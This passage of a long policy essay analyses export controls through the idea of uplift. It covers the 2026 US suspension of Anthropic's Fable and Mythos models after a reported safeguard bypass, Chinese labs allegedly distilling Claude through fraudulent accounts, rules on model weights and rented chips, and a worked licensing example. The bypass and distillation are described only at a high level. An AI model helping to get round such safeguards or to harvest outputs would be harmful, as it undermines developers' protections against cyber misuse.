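On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Fable, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known organisations more than they trusted filters on a model open to the public. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable became available again the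 next day. The National Law Review noted that Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions in July.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce. Anthropic and the administration had been fighting for months over the military's use of Anthropic's models. Nothing published shows that this dispute caused the order, but it gives outsiders a reason to want evidence beyond the government's statements.

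### What would a foreign intelligence service have gained?

Anthropic's main defence, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), was that the bypass had turned up a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that it gave "no Mythos-specific uplift". After further tests, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

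If those results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost nothing new. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. But the tests cover only the flaws that Amazon's researchers looked for. A weaker model may match Fable on those and fail on harder ones, so the officials' worry would be reasonable if the same bypass also worked on harder tasks. Anthropic says the bypass did not expose the abilities that set Mythos apart. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, and the Amazon report is not public.

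It is also unclear whether the flaws were already known. In its first statement, Anthropic said they were. The Mayer Brown lawyers, summarising press reports, describe a concern that the bypass gave access to Mythos's unrestricted abilities, including finding previously unknown flaws. This matters a great deal for uplift, because a software maker may already have repaired a known flaw, while an unknown one leaves every user exposed.

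The government has published no estimate of which capabilities the recipient lacked. A military intelligence service in China or Russia already employs skilled hackers, so an assessor would expect the model to save them time or let them attack more targets, rather than teach them new skills. How much time it would save depends on what they can do with Chinese models, and officials have not said whether anyone compared the model with those.

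A ban on every foreign national also doesn't account for the chance of diversion. It covers a Canadian programmer and a Russian officer equally, and an officer with a false identity or an American accomplice might get past it. The Mythos order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom had presumably worked on the model and would keep that knowledge even if they could not log in. BIS had left deemed exports out of its 2022 chip controls, and the exemption of 26 June brought the order closer to that policy.

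Nobody has explained how the risk fell between 12 and 30 June. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Blocking the technique reduced the risk only if the technique provided uplift, and even then the remaining risk depends on techniques that nobody has found yet. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and judged both sets extraordinarily strong, so it is unclear why the old set justified a worldwide ban.

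Anthropic and several partners have since proposed scoring each bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack still needs and how easily others could find it. This would at least make some of these questions explicit. The first criterion comes close to measuring uplift, but its baseline of existing tools would rise with every new model.

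### Is remote use an export?

A foreign customer who uses Fable sends text to a server and gets text back, while the model stays where it is. According to the Mayer Brown lawyers, BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies widely relied on that advice, and it was still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote his letter. Members of Congress had also proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests they thought BIS had none.

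The lawyers also object that controlled "technology" has to be information required to develop, produce or use a listed item, and the letter doesn't identify the item. They add that the rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for the whole world. But they accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for its concern. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the department's authority.

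Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* says it is new to apply rules about separate transfers between two parties to a service that anyone can use at any time. An officer who licenses a machine can list what will cross the border, but a model's output depends on what the customer later asks.

The government's position is easier to defend on uplift grounds than on legal ones. A foreign agency that receives working attack code from an American server gains as much, at least for that attack, as if it ran the model on its own servers. But most answers have nothing to do with attacks, so a rule that treats every answer as an export restricts far more than the dangerous ones. The lawyers suggest that BIS could instead publish the technical limits it is concerned about, so that all developers could tell in advance whether a model is controlled.

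### Limits by function, by customer and by country

OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to selected, government-approved partners, and planned a wider release within weeks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't want this to become the normal process, and that both companies asked for a fixed procedure instead of case-by-case decisions.

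OpenAI itself set the limits on its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity and that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. Two days later it began a broader release of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. It planned to loosen the cyber safeguards for more users through a programme called Daybreak.

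The arrangement resembles Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos. In both cases the public can use the model for ordinary work, and the developer decides who may use its most dangerous functions. Lutnick's order instead took every function, including help with a spreadsheet, away from people of certain nationalities. Restricting specific functions blocks fewer harmless uses, but it works only as well as the filter that recognises cyber requests, and vetted testers can still misuse their access or lose control of their accounts.

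Developers also refuse customers based on their country. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms in countries it does not serve. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore cannot avoid the ban by giving a local address.

Ownership is some evidence about diversion, since a parent company can demand that its subsidiary share what it learns, but it is no evidence about uplift. The ownership rule treats a Chinese-owned shoe retailer the same as a Chinese-owned AI laboratory, and an intelligence service could evade it by using a company with no visible Chinese owner. For filtered use, where the developer can't interview each customer, a crude rule like this may be the best available. For fine-tuning, engineering help or reduced safeguards,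 the developer normally signs a contract with a named customer and can ask the same questions a licensing officer would.

### Learning from a model's answers

Ordinary access to a strong model can also transfer know-how to a weaker one. In distillation, a developer sends the strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains the weaker model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the strong model's weights to do this.

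DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 shows how much a smaller model can gain from training on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a hard American mathematics competition. A model of the same size and family that DeepSeek instead trained at length by trial and error solved 47 per cent. Nobody objected to DeepSeek's use of R1, because DeepSeek owned it, but there is a dispute over companies that collect a competitor's answers against its terms of use.

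In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek was still trying to do this with its models. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its evidence included IP addresses, account data and patterns in the requests. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

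None of the three companies immediately answered reporters' questions about Anthropic's accusation. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier accusation when it published the R1 work in *Nature* in 2025, writing that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it used contained text from OpenAI's models. After the White House accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in April 2026, China's foreign ministry called the claim groundless.

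Anthropic's evidence shows who sent the requests more clearly than what the companies did with the answers, because Anthropic can't see inside their training runs. If each exchange became one training example, DeepSeek collected less than a fifth as many examples as it had used to train its own small models, while MiniMax collected about sixteen times as many as DeepSeek had used. This comparison is rough, since one long exchange about a programming task may teach a model more than a hundred short answers would.

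To estimate the uplift, an assessor would need to know how good the student model would have been with another teacher. Anyone can use several strong open-weight models as teachers, so the uplift from Claude is only the improvement beyond what those models could have provided. An accuser could narrow the question by testing a suspect model on the skills the requests targeted, before and after the alleged collection.

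Filters that check one request at a time are a poor defence against someone training a student model on another model's answers, because each question may be harmless. The original model's developer has to notice the pattern across thousands of accounts, much as a licensing office needs a running record for each buyer. If the student model's developer publishes the student's weights, people who never had access to the original model can keep some of its capabilities.

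### The American control on model weights

The United States briefly regulated access to model weights, the most complete form of access. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required a licence for the weights of advanced closed models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and BIS did not believe that any existing model had reached that level.

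The rule did not cover published weights, or any closed model trained with less computation than the most powerful published one. The second exclusion takes account of what a buyer could already get, since a buyer gains little from a closed model that is worse than a free one. But training computation is a rough measure of quality, as DeepSeek's V3 shows, so a closed model could be excluded and still be better than any published model.

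In May 2025 the government announced that it would not enforce the framework, but it left the text in the regulations. An interim final rule removed the weight control with effect from 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The removal is in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026) and could still revise the rule.

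In five months, the Commerce Department restricted filtered answers from one company's model and removed the only control written for model weights. The practical effect of the removal is limited because the department hadn't been enforcing the control, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have strong commercial reasons to keep the weights of their best models private. The general rules on weapons and military intelligence also remain. According to The National Law Review's description in July, the H200 chip rule has a narrower condition that requires cloud companies receiving the chips to commit not to transfer model weights trained on them.

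### Renting the chips

The same November rule restricts remote access to computing power, which is different from access to a model. A customer who rents chips can train or run its own model, but gets no answers or teaching. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia.

Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Russia or certain other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that the limit is equivalent to 758 Nvidia H100 chips. A rented cluster the size of DeepSeek's, with 2,048 H800s, would be nearly three times the limit, because an H800 has about the same processing score as an H100.

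The exporter has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The rule also covers indirect help. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a licence is required when a customer uses the rented computing power to train or supply models for a covered company.

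The text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could apparently rent the same chips in Texas without triggering this rule, even though they would be as useful to it there as in Malaysia.

The rule has a firmer legal basis than the June letter in one respect, because BIS attaches most of the conditions to physical chips that cross a border. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) casts doubt on whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule, because BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. The Remote Access Security Act might have settled the question. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) notes that the House passed the bill, but it had not become law when BIS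 issued the rule.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would require a licence to export the core technology of any large model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities.

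Core technology includes a model's weights, source code and design, as well as methods for making training and use more efficient. A Chinese engineer who taught DeepSeek's methods to a foreign company might therefore be passing on controlled know-how, if the methods came from a covered model and were not already public. The draft would completely ban some exports, including those of certain tools for generating malicious code.

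The ministry distinguishes between using a model and receiving it. Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and APIs. Installing one on infrastructure abroad would count as an export, although a Chinese company that runs its own servers overseas might get a licence automatically. This reflects the difference in uplift better than the American order of June did, because it allows access to a model's answers but controls transfers that let a recipient build its own systems. It would do little to stop a foreign user who wants the answers for an attack, and it would not prevent users from distilling a model through an API.

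ChinaTalk (2026) found no released Chinese model above the computing threshold in October, but four above two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The parameter test suits Chinese developers' mixture-of-experts designs better than the computing test, but developers can easily avoid it by building slightly smaller models. The ranking test is the vaguest, because rankings differ and the draft doesn't specify which to use.

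The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry gives safety as the purpose of the controls and mentions the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who also speak of preventing the outflow of core technologies. Both aims are plausible. The list includes chip design and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators, which are far more useful to a commercial rival than to a hacker.

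| Measure | Remote use of a model | Receiving the weights | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework, January 2025 | No model-use control | Licence for advanced closed models | Removed on 19 November |
| US order on Fable and Mythos | Licence for any foreign person | Covered as part of the model | Lifted on 30 June |
| US remote-access rule | Covers rented chips, not use of a model | Not covered as such | In force, open to comment |
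| China's draft catalogue | Outside the controls | Licence for covered models, unless already public | Proposal; registration in force |

The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue as a proposal on 3 December. But a temporary duty to register has applied since 16 October. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) warns companies not to confuse registration with the proposed licence, because a company that licenses listed technology abroad must register now but doesn't yet need that licence.

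The hardest case is a new open-weight model. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises automatic licences for open-source work, but a model isn't public until someone first releases it. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract and leaves developers to judge whether to report them. Until the ministry settles the point, a developer about to publish a model of more than two trillion parameters can't be sure whether the upload is an export, and it has a reason to publish before the rule is final.

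## Setting the threshold, the conditions and the follow-up

If a placement is estimated to raise a customer's chance of making missile parts by 0.024, an official still has to decide whether that uplift is too much and whether a smaller version of the training would be acceptable. The main American, British and European government standards for such decisions don't set a numerical threshold.

### The standards reviewers use

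The United States has changed its standard for exports that could aid China's military. Under the Federal Register's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), officials by default refused items that would make a "direct and significant contribution" to China's military capabilities. The Federal Register's *Amendments to National Security License Review Policy Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2020) replaced this test with a "material contribution" to the development, production, maintenance, repair or operation of weapons systems. BIS's *Part 742* (April 2026 text) keeps the newer test for China. The test applies to goods and technology that the United States lists for national security reasons, and officials still generally approve exports to civil users for civil purposes.

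Under the old wording, a supplier could argue that a course at a civil laboratory contributed to a weapon only indirectly. The new wording removes that argument, although the rule doesn't define "material". The new wording also names maintenance, repair and operation, which suppliers often support through training. It is narrower in one respect, because it refers to weapons systems and their parts rather than military capabilities in general. BIS nevertheless called the new policy more restrictive, and expected some companies to stop applying because they knew officials would refuse them.

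The old wording still applies to exports to China that would contribute to nuclear weapons and their delivery systems. This makes little practical difference, because officials also apply the newer test to listed nuclear items going to China, and an application must satisfy every policy that covers it.

The American test also gives no method for combining the size of a contribution with its likelihood. BIS lists the significance of the item and the risk of diversion as separate factors. A reviewer would probably call the machine-tool placement's contribution material based on its gain of 0.30, but might not based on the 0.024 left after allowing for diversion and substitution. BIS is stricter about chemical and biological weapons, where officials treat anything intended for a weapons programme as a material contribution, however small.

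The American standard for nuclear assistance is closer to an uplift calculation. Under the eCFR's *Grant of specific authorization*, the energy secretary approves assistance that is not "inimical" to American interests. The secretary has to consider how significant the help is compared with the country's existing nuclear capabilities (the bottleneck question) and whether comparable help is available elsewhere (the substitute trainer question).

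The UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) reproduces Britain's eight licensing criteria in full. Ministers refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" of certain harms, such as internal repression or terrorism. This sets a threshold for likelihood, whereas the American test concerns the size of the contribution. For diversion, however, ministers only have to take the risk into account. The factors they consider include "unintended technology transfer" and the recipient's technical ability to use the item. The second factor can mislead an assessor, because a recipient that can't use a machine today may be able to after training.

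As trade secretary, Trevelyan confirmed to Parliament in *Trade Policy Update* (2021) that the criteria also apply to technical assistance wherever British law controls it. She added that the government would not refuse a licence over a "purely theoretical risk".

The European Union has no single threshold. Article 15 of its *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) requires national authorities to take account of all relevant considerations, including treaty obligations, sanctions, foreign and security policy, the intended end use and the risk of diversion. Article 8 covers some indirect help because it applies to assistance with items that may be intended only "in part" for a weapons use, so a mostly civil project can still need a licence. Each country decides for itself, so two authorities could reach different decisions about the same training course.

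| Standard | When officials refuse | Treatment of indirect help |
|---|---|---|
| US exports to China, 2007 to 2020 | Presumed refusal for a direct and significant contribution to military capabilities | "Direct" could exclude it |
| US exports to China, since 2020 | Presumed refusal for a material contribution to weapons systems | Includes help with maintenance, repair and operation |
| US nuclear assistance | When the help is inimical to American interests | Compares the help with existing capabilities and other sources |
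| UK criteria | Clear risk of certain harms; a judgement about diversion | Lists unintended technology transfer |
| EU regulation | No fixed threshold | Considers end use and diversion, including partial weapons use |

### Weighing harm against benefit

An assessor can turn the estimate into a threshold by comparing expected harm with expected benefit. The supplier should provide the training only if

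*benefit > expected uplift × harm if the recipient gains the capability*

The highest acceptable uplift is the benefit divided by the harm. Suppose the machine-tool placement is worth $10 million and the missile capability would do $1 billion of harm, after allowing for the chance that nobody ever uses the missiles. The highest acceptable uplift is then 0.01. The estimate of 0.024 and most of its likely range are above that, so the official should refuse the placement as it stands.

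Nobody can put an exact price on a missile programme, but officials have to state their assumptions to do the calculation. A minister who approves the placement knowing the estimate is valuing the harm at less than about $420 million or the benefit at more than $24 million.

Training can improve safety, for example by teaching reactor operators to shut down a plant in an emergency. It can also strengthen an alliance, advance research that both countries use, or keep a supplier in business. These benefits sometimes overlap with security. Kan records that some people in the dispute over satellite launches argued that using Chinese rockets served American security because it helped American satellite makers.

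The expected benefits must also be compared with what would happen if the supplier refused. If there is a 60% chance that another trainer would step in, a refusal deprives the customer of only 40% of the expected benefit, though the first supplier loses its whole fee. A supplier who lowers the estimate of harm because someone else would provide the training must lower the estimate of the customer's benefit by the same proportion.

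Official standards differ in how much weight they give an export's benefits. The US energy secretary may consider American political and economic interests, including competitiveness. British ministers consider whether an export would "overall" undermine peace and security, so a stabilising effect can offset a dangerous one. But once they find a clear risk that an item might be used for repression, they cannot weigh benefits against that risk. In the American test for China, the required study of the defence industry can add a reason to refuse an export but not to approve one.

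### The case for precaution

An expected-value calculation weighs a small chance of disaster in the same way as any other harm. Critics can point out that an official can reverse a refusal later but can't take back know-how once the course is over. If the possible harm is a nuclear weapon or an epidemic, it seems reasonable to demand better evidence of safety than an expected value provides.

Waiting can be worth more than approving or refusing immediately. Suppose that a three-month check would reveal whether the machine-tool customer has a missile order, and that the delay would cost $1 million of the $10 million benefit. Approving the placement now has an expected value of minus $14 million, and refusing it has a value of zero. There is a 0.8 chance that the check would find no missile order and the official could safely approve, so waiting is worth 0.8 × $9 million, or $7.2 million. A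 real check would be less reliable, but waiting could still be worthwhile even if the check had a considerable chance of missing an order.

The objection to precaution is that it can block nearly all teaching. If a biological weapon could do $1 trillion of harm and a biology degree is worth $10 million (a generous figure), the highest acceptable uplift is 1 in 100,000. If one student in 5,000 later joins a weapons programme, and the degree raises the programme's chance of success by 10 percentage points, the expected uplift is 1 in 50,000 and the university should refuse the student. If the degree adds only one point, the expected uplift is 1 in 500,000 and the university can admit the student. Nobody can measure that difference, so a rule that puts the burden of proof on the university would exclude almost everyone.

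Refusing to teach can also cause extreme harm. A country with too few trained biologists may respond badly to an epidemic, and a reactor run badly for lack of training endangers the country's neighbours as well. Precaution doesn't clearly favour either choice when both could lead to disaster.

A narrower version avoids this objection. Officials could demand strong evidence of safety only when they can name the skill the recipient lacks and explain how the course would help the recipient build a weapon. They could also keep a short list of subjects that always get stricter treatment. American nuclear rules treat sensitive nuclear technology this way, and also require the secretary to consider how fully international inspectors can check the country and whether they have found a serious breach. Stewart similarly favours targeted controls based on risk, partly because he expects effective controls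 to be controversial.

### Conditions, from cheap to expensive

An official can often remove much of the uplift by approving a request with conditions instead of refusing all of it, just as AI developers offer one model with different levels of access. There seems to be no controlled comparison of training with and without such conditions, so the evidence comes from individual cases. The order of the conditions below is approximate, because the burden of each one depends on the course.

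**A narrower syllabus** removes the subject that matches the bottleneck. For the machine-tool customer, the laboratory could teach everything except how to correct for heat distortion. The customer loses little if its civil work doesn't need that subject. But the people who do the teaching have to know the limit and follow it. Loral's licences for two other launches excluded failure investigations, but its engineers still carried one out. In Roth's laboratory, the students soon shared what their supervisors had tried to keep separate.

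**A ban on hands-on diagnosis** stops the trainer from examining the learner's own failures. The trainer can demonstrate a method on a standard part but can't explain why the customer's last fifty parts were faulty. This protects the kind of skill whose transfer most worried the American interagency team after the Long March review. The distinction is easy to apply to certain chemical plants because BIS lists staff training separately from consultation on specific problems. The ban is unsuitable when the failure is dangerous, because workers' lives may depend on the diagnosis.

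Requiring **named trainees** lets officials check each person's background and prevents the customer from sending a weapons engineer at the last minute. It doesn't stop trainees from teaching others afterwards, as staff did at the Chinese steel plants that received training.

**An approved assistance agreement** sets limits in a document that both sides sign. Under American munitions rules, a supplier normally needs State Department approval for such an agreement before providing a defense service. The agreement identifies the parties, describes the help and says how long it will last. These terms make a breach easier to prove, but the supplier still has to follow them. In 2000, Lockheed Martin paid a $13 million settlement over its assessment of a Chinese rocket motor. The Defense Department had blacked out most of the company's report, but American officials alleged that an unedited copy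 had already gone out.

**Government monitors** can interrupt a conversation before the learner hears the answer. No monitor attended the 1996 review meetings, and two years later Congress required monitoring of foreign satellite launches, at the companies' expense. Monitors have to understand the subject well. The Long March reviewers may have helped China most by asking about a flat signal, and a monitor watching for secret drawings might not have seen a problem with that question. Agreements between governments can support monitors, but they also need enforcement. China signed agreements to safeguard American satellite technology in 1988 and 1993, and Kan leaves open whether China kept to them.

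**Staged delivery** holds back the most valuable part until the recipient has met its earlier commitments. Timing can matter a great deal, as it did for the Chinese steel plants that had machinery but no training when the Soviet experts left. Staging is expensive because instructors have to travel twice and the recipient can't plan with confidence. It also gives the supplier no control over what the recipient learned in the first stage. The American rule on uranium enrichment goes further and requires the recipient to accept equipment under conditions that don't let it copy the plant.

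**Limits on later contact** stop a short course from becoming years of private advice. An American licence for a missile-related item ordinarily covers the minimum know-how needed to run and repair it, but BIS can add a condition that excludes this know-how. Without that condition, the supplier may also send software that corrects defects, as long as it doesn't improve the item's performance. A ban on all contact could leave the customer with a machine it can't repair, and officials would struggle to detect private messages between a teacher and a former student. Requiring repair questions to go through a single logged address is easier to enforce than a total ban.

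### Following up

The follow-up begins before the training, when the assessor records the expected result. Suppose the machine-tool customer scraps 40 per cent of its most difficult parts, and the assessor expects the approved course to reduce this to 35 per cent within a year. If the figure falls to 10 per cent, either the trainers taught more than the licence allowed or the assessor misjudged what the customer lacked. If it doesn't fall, the customer absorbed less than expected, and the next request may need fewer conditions.

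The supplier should record who attended, what the trainers covered, and any questions outside the syllabus, and log any later contact. The customer should report when a trainee changes employer. These records can reveal errors in different parts of the estimate. Diversion becomes more likely if a trainee moves to a missile institute, and substitution becomes more likely if a second company offers the same course.

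Officials should follow up refusals as well, because refused applicants are one of the few sources of direct evidence governments have about what happens without the assistance. If a customer finds an equally good trainer within six months of a refusal, the assessor set the chance of substitution too low. If the customer is still struggling two years later, the refusal probably mattered.

Current inspections mostly measure whether companies comply with the rules. British inspectors carried out 383 compliance checks in 2025, according to the UK Government, and found 24 per cent of companies non-compliant on a first check but only 8 per cent on a revisit. This suggests inspection improves compliance, although some companies may simply have tidied their records before the inspector returned. The figures cover matters such as exports to the wrong destination and missing permissions, but not what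 the recipients learned or did with that knowledge.

A licence should state what will stop the training. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) let the energy secretary revoke permission for nuclear assistance because of a false statement, a missing report or a later finding that the help was harmful to American interests. A licence for a course could also list an unapproved trainee or a refusal to allow a site visit. Stopping the training can't undo what the supplier has already taught, so the checks should come before the most valuable sessions rather than at the end of the year.

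### A request to train chemical workers

Suppose an American engineering company applies to train eight operators from a foreign pesticide factory. The factory makes a chemical that is on the control list because it also has a weapons use. Two recent leaks have injured workers. The company proposes a two-week course on steady operation, leak detection and emergency shutdown, followed by a year of help with any production problem.

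The licensing officer finds that the factory has run at full output for nine years and that its sales match its output. The officer estimates a 0.05 chance of diversion and a 0.5 chance that no other trainer would step in. If diversion occurred, the whole package would add 0.10 to a weapons programme's chance of success, mostly because the year of troubleshooting would teach the staff to solve problems in unfamiliar processes. The officer puts the harm from a successful programme at $5 billion and the benefit of the training at $10 million.

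| Version of the request | Gain if diverted | Expected uplift | Expected harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course and a year of troubleshooting | 0.10 | 0.0025 | $12.5 million | $10 million |
| Course with conditions | 0.02 | 0.0005 | $2.5 million | $8 million |

The officer therefore removes general troubleshooting from the course and approves the rest for eight named operators. The trainers will use their own practice equipment, and for a year they may answer questions about leaks and shutdowns through one logged address. The second week will go ahead only after a visit to the factory. The officer also has to conclude that what remains would not make a material contribution to chemical weapons, because under the BIS rule no benefit can justify an export that would.

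Before the course begins, the factory asks to replace three operators with research chemists. The officer thinks an honest factory would make such a request one time in ten, and a factory planning diversion would make it four times in ten. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives, the chance of diversion rises from 0.05 to about 0.17. The expected harm rises to about $8.7 million, which is more than the benefit, so the officer suspends the licence until the factory explains the change. The officer learns that the three operators have left the company. The factory offers three other operators, so the officer restores the original estimate and lets the course proceed.

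Suppose instead that the factory in the original application is new and has never completed a usable batch, because its staff can't keep the process steady. Its leaks happened during failed attempts to start production. The narrower course would supply the missing skill and add 0.30, compared with 0.02 for experienced operators. The expected uplift is 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0075, and the expected harm is $37.5 million. Even if helping a new factory to open doubled the benefit to $16 million, the harm would be more than twice as large.

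Further conditions wouldn't help much, because the main safety lesson, steady operation, is also the skill a weapons programme would need. The officer refuses the course but tells the company that it may send published safety guidance to the factory. If the factory later reaches steady production without the company's help, the officer can reconsider the request, since the course would no longer provide most of the uplift.
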